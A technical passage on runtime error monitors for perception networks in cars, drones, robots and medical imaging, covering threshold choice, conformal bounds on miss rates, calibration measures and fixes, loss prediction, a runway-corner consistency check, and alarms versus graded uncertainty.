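The monitor computes the same scores in every row, so the share of errors caught ranges from 61% to 97% only because the threshold moves. When the threshold is set with the g-mean, tuning on the other eight threats instead of the real one loses nearly 27 percentage points. This is an extreme case, because among the monitors that separated errors well, Dang and colleagues picked the one where the tuning sets differed most.

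They also tested the common practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct outputs. This caught fewer errors than tuning with the g-mean and scored worse on both F1 and the g-mean, but it raised fewer false alarms. It could still be the right choice for a car, because the g-mean ignores how rare errors are and a car could not operate with the false alarm rates of around 30% in the table.

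A monitor's other settings have the same problem. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often tune novelty detectors on an arbitrary set of unfamiliar images, which may not resemble what the system later encounters. They propose a tuning method that uses only the network's training data. It consistently beat simpler approaches for detectors with many settings and was about as good for those with few.

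### Bounding the miss rate

The developer can also start from the highest tolerable miss rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking, then gives the threshold.

Collect n past errors that played no part in building the monitor, and sort their error scores from lowest to highest. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and raise an alarm whenever a score reaches it. When a new error occurs, its score can fall in any of n + 1 places in the order: below all the old scores, between two of them, or above them all. If the new error is the same kind of event as the old ones, each place is equally likely. The monitor misses the new error only if its score falls below the k-th lowest old score, which means in one of the first k places. Therefore

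P(miss) ≤ k / (n + 1)

The probability can be lower than this if scores tie, because a tie with the threshold raises an alarm.

The strictest choice is k = 1, which raises an alarm for anything at least as suspect as the least suspect past error. The bound is then 1/(n + 1), so a bound of 5% requires at least 19 past errors and a bound of 1% requires at least 99. With 99 past errors and a target of 5%, the developer can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, so that it depends less on a single unusual error.

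A monitor is nearly useless if its threshold is set from too few past errors. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a warning rule based only on the order of the scores cannot have a false alarm rate below 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number of past errors and ε is the permitted miss rate. With nine past errors and a permitted miss rate of 5%, such a rule must raise an alarm on at least half of all correct outputs.

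Luo and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to come too close. The system forecasts road users' movements and uses the predicted distance as its score. They calibrated it on 50 to 70 dangerous situations from recordings in Boston and Singapore. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. They also used synthetic objects to test a system that predicts whether a robot will fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, it missed 5% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 11%. With a 10% target, the false alarm rate fell to 4%.

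They then replaced the robot's score with random numbers. The miss rate still stayed within the bound, but between 90% and 95% of successful grasps triggered an alarm. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that a monitor can recognise errors, since a weak monitor can meet it by raising alarms almost all the time. With TRIM, the lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, false alarms increased as the monitor caught more errors. To catch half of the scans with errors, it had to flag 24% of the correct ones. To catch 90%, it had to flag 64%, and at 99% every version they tested flagged more than 90%.

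### How far one calibration set can be trusted

The bound k/(n + 1) is an average over all the sets of past errors that the developer might have collected, so the true miss rate for a particular set can exceed it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the true rate for a single set follows a beta distribution if the scores are independent. If the threshold is the lowest score among 19 past errors, the true miss rate has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

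Farid and colleagues make this their main objection to conformal thresholds, because a developer usually has only one set of past errors. Collecting more errors can address the objection. With 59 independent errors and the threshold set at the lowest score among them, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a 1% miss rate, the same confidence requires 299 errors. The general inequality that Luo and colleagues use for comparison would require about 600 errors for the 5% target, but it also covers thresholds that miss some of the past errors.

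Luo and colleagues report that the miss rate varies between calibration sets with a variance of 0.0014 for a target of 6%. They call this very low, but it is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Some of this spread comes from their small test sets, but a developer who needs the miss rate to stay near 6% should not rely on the average alone.

Farid and colleagues use a different guarantee, from PAC-Bayes theory, that holds with a chosen confidence for the training set the developer has. In its basic form it bounds the share of runs that the predictor gets wrong, counting misses and false alarms together:

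true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

N is the number of training runs, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and KL measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point. Even if KL is zero and δ is 1%, the extra term is 2.2 percentage points for 10,000 runs and 27 points for 50 runs. This guarantee therefore needs far more data than conformal prediction. Farid and colleagues also derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms.

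The data came from simulations of a drone flying among obstacles. A predictor had to warn of a crash half a second ahead, about how long the drone needs to stop. The bound was 12.8%, and the predictor misjudged 10.1% of new simulated flights and one of 15 real ones. In a harder setting with hidden obstacles, the bound was 15.4%, and the predictor misjudged 12.5% of simulated flights and two of 15 real ones.

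All three mistakes on real flights were false alarms. But only 11 of these flights would have ended in a crash, so a true miss rate above 20% could easily have produced no misses. The real drone also received artificial depth images, computed from a motion-capture system that tracked the room, so the flights tested real flight behaviour but not the flaws of a real camera.

### When new errors differ from old ones

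The derivation of the conformal bound assumed that the new error was equally likely to take any place in the order. Formally, the errors must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old errors and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

Images from the same event can easily violate it. If a network misses one pedestrian in 40 consecutive images, the developer has 40 nearly identical scores from one error. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking one trajectory from each recorded scene. Feldman and colleagues had a person watch drone flights and stop each one when it became unsafe. They used only that final moment, so their bound applies to whole flights. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) also counts whole runs, and treats a warning that comes too late as a miss. With 50 unsafe runs for calibration, the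 measured miss rates stayed below the bound.

A dataset can contain far fewer separate events than images. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a given runway in the same data split because such images are so similar. Their validation set had 1,458 images but only five runways. If each runway supplied one independent error, the tightest possible bound on the miss rate would be 1/6, or 17%.

The guarantee still holds if errors become more or less frequent, because the threshold depends only on the scores of errors, but it can fail if the kind of error changes. For example, if many errors now occur in fog and the monitor gives them low scores, the true miss rate rises while the calculated bound stays at 5%. Luo and colleagues could not have detected this problem in their driving and grasping tests, because they shuffled all the data before dividing it into calibration and test sets.

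Even without distribution shift, a monitor can meet the bound overall while missing many of the errors in one condition. If one error in ten occurs in rain, a monitor that misses half of those errors and no others has a miss rate of 5%. Luo and colleagues leave separate guarantees for conditions such as rain to future work.

Conformal methods can bound the false alarm rate in the same way, using correct outputs instead of errors, and they have the same limit. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots controlled by large neural networks, restricts its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that scores on successful runs were similar for familiar and new tasks. This suggests that the false alarm rate may stay similar on new tasks, but it doesn't show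 that failures on those tasks score high enough to be caught.

A developer could try to correct the threshold during operation, using the scores of unlabelled inputs. Balachandran proves that this has a limit for novelty detectors. Suppose a detector may flag at most 10% of familiar inputs, and 14.5% of inputs now have high scores. Either familiar inputs have changed harmlessly, or 5% of inputs are novel and the other high scores come from familiar inputs, as usual. The unlabelled scores can be identical in both cases. To stay within 10% in the harmless case, the detector may flag only 10 of every 14.5 high-scoring inputs, so in the other case it catches at most 69% of the novel ones. Balachandran's method kept false alarms below the allowed rate, but typically caught only about two-thirds of what an ideal threshold would have caught.

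### Why most alarms are false

A threshold that looks strict can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a network processes 10,000 frames and gets 100 of them wrong. A monitor that flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct frames will raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Network right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
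| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right.

If π is the share of outputs that are wrong, r the share of errors caught and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The share of correct alarms falls as the network improves. If only 0.1% of frames are wrong, the same monitor raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% are correct. At the original error rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

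The threshold may still be right even if only a small share of alarms are true. In the table, there are 5.5 false alarms for every true one, so the alarms are worthwhile on average if a miss does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. This may be the case if an alarm only makes the car slow slightly, but it is unlikely to be if the alarm makes the car brake hard.

### Waiting for several alarms

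One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when several frames agree. The table shows the effect on the same monitor if its results are independent across frames. The last column also assumes that the network's error continues for at least five frames.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm at a given frame | Chance of catching the error within five frames |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 5% | over 99.9% |
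| Three alarms in a row | 0.0125% | 87% |
| Three alarms in the last five frames | 0.12% | 99.1% |

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the 495 false alarms to about one, but it would also delay the warning. At ten frames a second, the third alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 45 mph travels four metres in that time. The delay is longer if the monitor is less sensitive. If it catches only half of the frames with errors, three alarms in a row take 14 frames on average, compared with two for a single alarm. An error that lasts only two frames never triggers the alarm.

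Allowing gaps, as in the last row of the table, catches more errors with a modest increase in false alarms. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) describes such a filter, which works over about 0.4 seconds of video. The filter uses a lower count to switch the alarm off than to switch it on, so that the alarm doesn't flicker.

This calculation is too optimistic because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. If a low sun causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Suppose the 495 false alarms come in 11 bursts of 45 frames. Requiring three alarms in a row removes only the first two of each burst, so 473 remain and the car still reacts 11 times. Misses cluster too, so the 10 missed errors could all involve a single pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, and no filter can help if the monitor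 never raises an alarm.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that alarms based on single frames can be frequent enough to disrupt a system's operation. One of their detectors instead adds up evidence with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. With e_t as the score of frame t, a simple version is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − d)

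The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The constant d should lie above the usual score, so that S stays near zero in normal operation. With d = 0.3 and h = 1, two frames with a score of 0.9 bring S to 1.2 and raise an alarm. A single such frame brings S only to 0.6, and normal scores of 0.1 then return it to zero within three frames. A steady score of 0.5 raises an alarm after six frames, but a monitor that compared each frame's score with a threshold of 0.6 would never raise one.

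Choosing the threshold h still means trading false alarms against delay. *OT-DETECT* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect attacks on control systems, shows that a higher h improves control of false alarms but weakens the guarantees on missed attacks and delay. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), three versions of CUSUM took 3, 5 and 8 samples on average to detect that a driving scene had become unfamiliar. At ten samples a second, a car going 45 mph would travel six metres before even the fastest version detected the change.

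At the same false alarm rate, though, combining frames can be faster than judging each one alone. A single-frame detector needs a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, and may then wait a long time for a frame that exceeds it. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) reports that accumulating evidence over frames found objects with less delay than single-frame detection at every false alarm rate tested. The gain for error monitors may be smaller. When Yatbaz and colleagues gave one version of TRIM eight lidar scans instead of one, the false alarm rate with 95% of errors caught fell only from 82.6% to 77.4%.

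Requiring two different signals to agree avoids the wait. If two monitors err independently, and each catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct outputs, both raise an alarm on 81% of errors and 0.25% of correct outputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies this rule to one signal based on the robot's observations and another based on its planned actions. The combination caught 91% of failures. A more sensitive variant caught all of them, but with many more false alarms.

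## Making a graded uncertainty trustworthy

A graded uncertainty must match how often the network is wrong, and it must differ enough between good and bad outputs to be useful. For example, a car that slows slightly at an estimated 5% chance of error and brakes at 30% will behave badly if the actual chance is 15% in both cases.

### Measuring calibration

Let q be the probability of error that the monitor reports. The monitor is calibrated if, for every value of q,

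P(network is wrong | reported probability = q) = q

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define the same property for a classifier's confidence. No finite test can check every value of q, so testers sort the outputs into bins with similar values and compare each bin's average q with its actual error rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

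ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |error rate in bin b − average q in bin b|

The table works this out for 1,000 outputs in three bins.

| Bin | Outputs | Average q | Errors | Error rate | Gap | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 2% | 40 | 5% | 3 points | 2.4 points |
| Middle | 150 | 20% | 45 | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| High | 50 | 60% | 25 | 50% | 10 points | 0.5 points |

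The ECE is 4.4 percentage points, or 0.044. Although that looks small, the low bin should worry a developer, because the monitor's uncertainty values imply 16 errors among its 800 outputs and there were 40. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it would be 10 points, the gap in the other two bins, so it would not reflect the problem in the low bin.

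The gap in the high bin may also be due to chance. With 50 outputs and a true error rate of 60%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. In the low bin, the standard deviation would be only 0.5 points, so the gap there is the strongest evidence of a fault, even though it is the smallest in the table.

### Calibrated and useless

The network in the table was wrong on 110 of 1,000 outputs. A monitor that reported an 11% chance of error for every output would therefore have an ECE of zero, but it would be useless because the planner would have to treat a clear view of an empty road like a blurred shape in front of the car. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) compares this to forecasting the same chance of rain every day of the year. The forecast is calibrated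 if it matches the share of days with rain, but a forecaster who considers the season can do better.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises both faults. With e = 1 for a wrong output and e = 0 for a right one, it is the average of

(q − e)²

and lower is better. The next table assumes that every output in a bin gets that bin's average q.

| Monitor | ECE | Brier score |
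|---|---|---|
| Reports 2%, 20% or 60% | 0.044 | 0.085 |
| Same bins, corrected to 5%, 30% or 50% | 0 | 0.082 |
| Reports 11% for every output | 0 | 0.098 |

The miscalibrated monitor beats the constant one, and correcting its numbers improves it only slightly. The Brier score splits into parts that explain why:

Brier = average squared gap + π(1 − π) − spread

Here π is the overall error rate, and the spread is the average squared distance between a bin's error rate and π. For the uncorrected monitor, this gives 0.003 + 0.098 − 0.016 = 0.085. Recalibration can remove only the 0.003. To improve further, the developer needs a signal that better separates right outputs from wrong ones.

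For a position or distance, the graded uncertainty is often an interval, and the equivalent of calibration is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. 90% intervals should contain it nine times in ten. A monitor can reach that coverage by giving every cyclist the same wide interval, such as 12 metres ahead, give or take 6, so test results should include the width of the intervals as well as their coverage. Valentin and colleagues call this second property sharpness and measure it by the predicted standard deviation.

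### Correcting the numbers

Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 was well above its accuracy. A much older five-layer design was less accurate, but its confidence nearly matched its accuracy. They suggest that the training loss causes the overconfidence. Training minimises −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. Once the network gets nearly every training image right, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images got worse, so the network became more accurate but also more overconfident.

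The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number T before softmax. The developer finds T as follows:

1. Freeze the network and run it on labelled images it has not trained on.
2. Divide the raw scores by a candidate T and apply softmax.
3. Average −ln p over all the images.
4. Repeat with other candidates and keep the T with the lowest average.

Suppose 100 held-out images all have the raw scores 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle, and 80 show pedestrians, 15 bicycles and 5 vehicles. Without scaling, the network's confidence is 0.94 and the average loss is 0.72. With T = 3, the confidence drops to 0.61 and the loss is 0.71. The loss is lowest at about T = 1.6, where it is 0.62 and the confidence is 0.81, close to the 80% of images that show pedestrians.

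Dividing by T never changes which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting T alone was surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. But the correction is the same for every image, so it cannot fix a network that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) mentions a variant with one temperature per class, which would not fix that problem either.

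An error predictor needs a slightly different correction. Platt scaling takes its raw output z and computes

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

with a and b fitted on held-out data. It can undo the distortion that comes from giving rare errors more weight in training. With a weight of nine, an image with a 10% chance of error gets z = 0, or 50%, and setting a = 1 and b = −ln 9 brings this back to 10%. Histogram binning is even simpler, since it replaces each score with the error rate in its bin, as in the corrected monitor above. It needs enough errors in every bin for those rates to mean anything.

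### Conformal sets and intervals

Conformal prediction, which can bound an alarm's miss rate, can also turn a classifier's output into a set of possible classes. Suppose the developer wants the set to contain the true class 90% of the time and has 99 labelled images not used in training.

1. For each image, compute 1 − p, where p is the softmax value of the true class.
2. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because 90 is 90% of 99 + 1. Say it is 0.70.
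3. For a new image, include every class whose own score is at most 0.70, meaning every class with a softmax value of at least 0.30.

An image with softmax values of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 for pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle gets the set {pedestrian}. One with 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01 gets {pedestrian, bicycle}, so the planner can prepare for both. The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as the bound on an alarm's miss rate, and it also requires the new image to be exchangeable with the old ones.

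For a position, the score is the size of the error divided by the predicted standard deviation σ. If the 90th lowest of 99 scores is 2.1, the interval for a new image is the estimate plus or minus 2.1σ, which is about 1 pixel either way when σ = 0.5 pixels and 4.2 pixels when σ = 2. For a bell-shaped error distribution the factor should be about 1.64, so a factor of 2.1 also indicates that the predicted σ is too small. A developer can rank the errors without dividing by σ, but every interval then has the same width, so the planner can't use the width to identify doubtful estimates.

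Like the bound on misses, these guarantees hold only on average, so coverage may be much lower at dusk. A set also cannot contain a class outside the network's list, so if the classes are pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle, no set is right for a dog.

### Calibration when conditions change

All of these corrections assume that the held-out data resemble what the system will encounter. When the data differ, a problem known as distribution shift, both accuracy and calibration get worse. Ovadia and colleagues found this in a large 2019 comparison of methods for improving calibration, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* recounts. A monitor's uncertainty estimates therefore become unreliable just when errors become more common.

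More recent results show better calibration for some networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and current image classifiers on ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions. The older networks' calibration degraded substantially as the corruption became more severe, while the current networks' calibration remained stable. On natural shifts, the current networks even had a lower ECE than on familiar images.

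ECE can fall under shift even as the network makes more errors. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time but has an average confidence of 80%, so its ECE is at least 0.10. If fog then cuts its accuracy to 78% and its average confidence to 77%, the ECE may fall to 0.01 because accuracy is now closer to confidence, while the error rate has risen from 10% to 22%.

The improvement also does not extend to every modern network. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under 15 combinations of corruption type and severity. Models pretrained on satellite data had a higher ECE than general-purpose models in all 15. Training methods can help. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes one that kept ECE low at every severity of corruption and reached 2.4% on tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset, lower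 than every method it was compared with. On two other sets of natural shifts it was competitive but not clearly ahead, and temperature scaling often improved its calibration further.

These studies measure classifiers, and a developer cannot assume that the same holds for missed pedestrians or misplaced runway corners. Two problems would remain even with a perfectly stable network. First, if an object belongs to none of the known classes, every answer is wrong, so the reported error probability should be 100%. Second, a calibrated probability depends on how common errors are. Suppose a score corresponds to a 20% chance of error, or one error for every four correct outputs. If errors become five times as common relative to correct outputs, and the scores within each group are distributed as before, that score now corresponds to five errors for every four correct outputs, so it should mean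 a 56% chance of error. A conformal alarm would keep its miss rate through this change.

### Predicting the size of the loss

A novelty detector labels both a mildly unfamiliar image and a hopeless one as OOD, so its verdict is of little use to the planner. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, propose instead to predict the network's loss, which measures how bad an output is and is normally available only when the right answer is known. They first examined several popular detectors and found that the best threshold for one type and severity of shift does not necessarily suit another. But the detectors' underlying scores were often fairly strongly related to the loss, so reducing them to a yes-or-no verdict discarded information about it.

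Their monitor takes these scores as inputs to a generalised linear model, which is a weighted sum passed through a fixed function:

predicted loss = g(b + Σ w_j s_j)

Each s_j is a detector score, and training determines b and the weights w_j. For example, if g is the exponential function and the monitor uses a single score with b = −2 and w = 0.5, a score of 1 gives a predicted loss of 0.22 and a score of 3 gives 0.61.

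Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues trained the model on artificially altered images, for which they could compute the true loss. They then tested it on natural shifts, using several datasets with images of the same things from different sources. One task was to outline polyps, small growths in the bowel, in colonoscopy images. The predicted loss was off by 5% on average, which they equate to an average error of 0.03 in IoU, the overlap between the predicted and the true outline. If the predicted overlap were 0.80, the actual overlap would typically be between 0.77 and 0.83.

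An average error of 0.03 is precise enough to act on, but a few images could still have a badly wrong outline and a low predicted loss. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call the work a feasibility study. A similar idea had also failed before in the step from artificial to natural shifts. Guillory (2021), in *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, trained regression models on artificial shifts to predict a network's overall accuracy on a new set of images. Common measures of the distance between the old and new sets did not reliably predict the change in accuracy on natural shifts. Scores for individual images may carry over better, but a developer should check this on real images from the conditions that matter.

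The entropy of a classifier's output is already an estimate of its loss, and it equals the average loss on an image if the classifier's probabilities are right. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a separate loss predictor can beat this estimate only if the classifier fails at multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as on average. Conversely, where such a failure exists, a loss predictor can exploit it. For example, a network that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day could be calibrated overall, and a loss predictor that took brightness into account would then beat the entropy. A developer should therefore compare any loss predictor with the entropy first. If the predictor does better, it has also identified a group of images on which the network's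 confidence needs correcting.

The predicted loss is also uncertain, most of all on unfamiliar images. *Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation under Domain Shift with Heteroscedastic Regression* therefore proposes predicting both the accuracy of an outline and the uncertainty of that prediction. A hospital could then exclude a case if the expected accuracy is low or the estimate is too uncertain.

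### Checking runway corners against each other

A landing aircraft can check its perception network without examples of past errors, because the runway's dimensions are known. The 2025 system by Valentin and colleagues, which preceded their check for the features a runway network needs, combines this method with a graded uncertainty for each runway corner.

The network predicts the horizontal and vertical position of the four corners in the image. It also predicts a standard deviation σ for each of these eight coordinates, which it learns from its errors on the training images. The best version had an average error of 0.5 pixels, and all versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

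Valentin and colleagues warn against trusting σ alone, because the network can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar scenes. They adapt a method from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and correct its clock. If it receives more than four, it can check whether all the measured distances fit a single position, and a faulty satellite shows up as a misfit. The landing system does the same with runway corners:

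1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the eight predicted coordinates, giving less weight to coordinates with a large σ.
2. Calculate where the four corners should appear in the image from that position.
3. Subtract these coordinates from the predicted ones.
4. Divide each difference by its σ, square the results and add them up to get S.
5. Reject the predictions if S exceeds a threshold.

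If the errors really follow bell curves with the predicted σ, S follows a known distribution called chi-squared. Its shape depends on how many measurements are left over after the fit. Position and orientation take six numbers, so eight coordinates leave two, and for two the distribution has a simple form:

P(S > s) = e^(−s/2)

The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 9.2. If errors are of the predicted size, S is 2 or more about 37% of the time, so a value of 2 is unremarkable, but S is 20 or more only about once in 22,000 images.

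In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both the near corners and the misplaced far ones, so S exceeded the threshold and the system rejected the whole set. Valentin and colleagues then simulated a similar 184-metre error in all their validation images. The resulting values of S were clearly separated from those for the unaltered predictions, which closely followed the chi-squared curve.

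The test depends on calibration. On the validation images the network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing every σ by about 20%. Without that correction, nominal 95% intervals would contain the corner only about 90% of the time, and a threshold meant for 1% false alarms would produce about 4%. If σ is too large, S shrinks and the test misses faults. For example, doubling every σ reduces an S of 20 to 5, which passes. Valentin and colleagues prefer slight underconfidence and argue that it keeps the check more sensitive, but the formula implies that it makes the check less sensitive, even though a larger σ is the cautious choice for software that uses the position.

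The evidence is also narrower than the clear separation suggests. An error of 184 metres is large, and the simulation did not cover smaller ones. The training and validation images were split at random, so images of the same runway could appear in both sets, and the network may be less well calibrated at a new airport than it looks here. The check also cannot detect errors that are together consistent with a wrong aircraft position. With eight coordinates and six unknowns, the fit can absorb most patterns of error by changing the aircraft's estimated position and orientation. A random pattern would on average leave only a quarter of its squared size detectable. If the network mistook a parallel runway of the same shape for the right one, all four corners would fit perfectly, and the system would accept a position that is off by the distance between the runways.

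### Estimating running accuracy from alarms

A grade can also describe the network's recent accuracy rather than the quality of a single output. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, compute this running accuracy from the yes-or-no outputs of an ordinary OOD detector, without labels for the data seen on the road.

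Let t be the share of recent images that the detector flagged, r the share of unfamiliar images it flags in testing, and f the share of familiar ones. The flagged images are a mixture, t = r × p + f × (1 − p), where p is the true share of unfamiliar images. Solving for p gives

p = (t − f) / (r − f)

a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The estimated accuracy is then

(1 − p) × accuracy on familiar images + p × accuracy on unfamiliar images

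Suppose the detector flags 34 of the last 100 images, with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Then p is 0.24 / 0.8, or 30%. If the network is right on 93% of familiar images and 25% of unfamiliar ones, its estimated accuracy is 73%, below the 93% a developer would assume from the original test result.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues simulated image streams from five datasets and varied the share of unfamiliar images. The table shows the network's accuracy on each dataset and the balanced accuracy (the average of r and 1 − f) of the best detector they tried.

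| Dataset | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCT (wildlife cameras) | 87% | 31% | 89% |
| NICO++ (objects in different settings) | 93% | 24–27% | 90% |
| Office-31 (objects, different cameras) | 43% | 5% | 89% |
| Office-Home (photos, art and clip art) | 39% | 11–30% | 61% |
| Polyps (colonoscopies) | 90% | 33–74% | 75% |

The accuracy estimates were typically off by one to ten percentage points. The method did no better than assuming the original test accuracy still held when unfamiliar images were rare, but its error was often at least ten times smaller when they were common.

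A weak detector makes p unstable, because the formula divides by r − f. In a window of 100 independent images, chance alone moves t by about 5 points. This moves p by about 6 points with the NICO++ detector and about 23 with the Office-Home detector. The accuracy estimate for Office-Home is less unstable than this suggests, but only because the network there is also poor on familiar images. A longer window reduces the noise but makes the estimate react more slowly when conditions change.

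The estimate also requires labelled unfamiliar images that are about as hard as the ones the system will process. The polyp network was right on 71% of images from one hospital dataset and 33% from another. If a developer took the 71% as typical and half of the incoming images then came from the harder source, the method would estimate an accuracy of about 80% when the true figure was about 62%. Unforeseen conditions create this problem because the detector may flag the images as unfamiliar, but nobody has measured how the network performs on them.

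Most tests processed images in batches that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar. This suits video, where fog lasts for many frames. With mixed batches, the errors were much larger, and judging images one at a time worked better.

Attaching a cost to each outcome turns the accuracy estimate into an estimate of risk. For the polyp network, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used illustrative figures of $635 for a correct detection, $6,735 for a missed polyp and about $1,925 for a case that a doctor reviews. Once about 40% of images were unfamiliar, using the network without a detector cost more than having doctors review every case. With a detector that passed flagged images to a doctor, that threshold rose to about 90%. But when most images were unfamiliar, the estimated cost of the system without a detector was well below its true cost.

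*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether accuracy on unlabelled data has deteriorated since testing. Its statistical test uses features of the network's output that change under covariate shift and may indicate errors. An operator can use either method to detect that a fleet's cameras have become less reliable this week, but neither can determine whether the pedestrian ahead of a particular car is real.

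## Choosing between an alarm and a graded uncertainty

A graded uncertainty is at least as useful as an alarm if it is calibrated and the planning software or driver receiving it makes the best possible use of it, because the recipient can apply the alarm's threshold and ignore everything else. Neither condition can safely be assumed for errors that nobody foresaw.

### What a threshold discards

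Let q be the probability that the network's output is wrong, and C(a, q) the expected cost of action a. With a grade, the planner picks the cheapest action for each frame, so its average cost is

E[min_a C(a, q)]

With an alarm, it has to pick one action for all frames that raise the alarm and one for all frames that don't:

P(alarm) × min_a E[C(a, q) | alarm] + P(no alarm) × min_a E[C(a, q) | no alarm]

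The first loss can't exceed the second, because the action with the lowest loss for a single frame never has a higher loss than the action the planner picked for the whole group.

Suppose a car can continue, slow down or stop. Continuing causes a loss of 1,000 units if the output is wrong and none if it is right. Slowing causes a loss of 5 units from the delay and reduces the loss from an error to 300. Stopping causes a loss of 60 whether the output is right or wrong. The table shows the expected loss of each action for three kinds of frame, with the lowest in bold.

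| Error probability | Share of frames | Continue | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% | **1** | 5.3 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 4.5% | 50 | **20** | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 600 | 185 | **60** |

A planner given the grade takes the bold action each time, and its average loss per frame is 0.95 × 1 + 0.045 × 20 + 0.005 × 60 = 2.15. The best single alarm covers both the middle and the worst frames and makes the car slow down, for an average loss of 2.775. The average loss would be 3.95 if the car stopped at every one of those alarms, and 3.5 if the alarm stopped the car only for the worst frames.

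Without a monitor, the car would do best to continue every time, with a loss of 6.2. The best alarm therefore achieves about 85% of the reduction in loss that is possible with the grade. Most of the benefit comes from having a usable error score, and the rest depends on whether the score is given as an alarm or a grade.

The grade's advantage disappears if there are only two actions and their losses are fixed. If this car could only continue or stop, it should stop whenever the error probability exceeds 6%. An alarm with a 6% threshold leads to the same action as the grade in every frame, so both have a loss of 3.5. The grade still distinguishes a frame with an error probability of 5% from one with 0.1%, but the car continues in both.

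### When the grade is wrong

If the monitor wrongly gives the worst frames a grade of 0.05, the car slows for them when it should stop. The loss with the grade is then 2.775, and the grade no longer has an advantage over the alarm. If the monitor gives those frames 0.001, the car continues at full speed, and the loss is 4.85 with either the grade or the alarm. This is a silent failure, and the result is the same whether the monitor reports its mistaken score directly or compares it with a threshold first.

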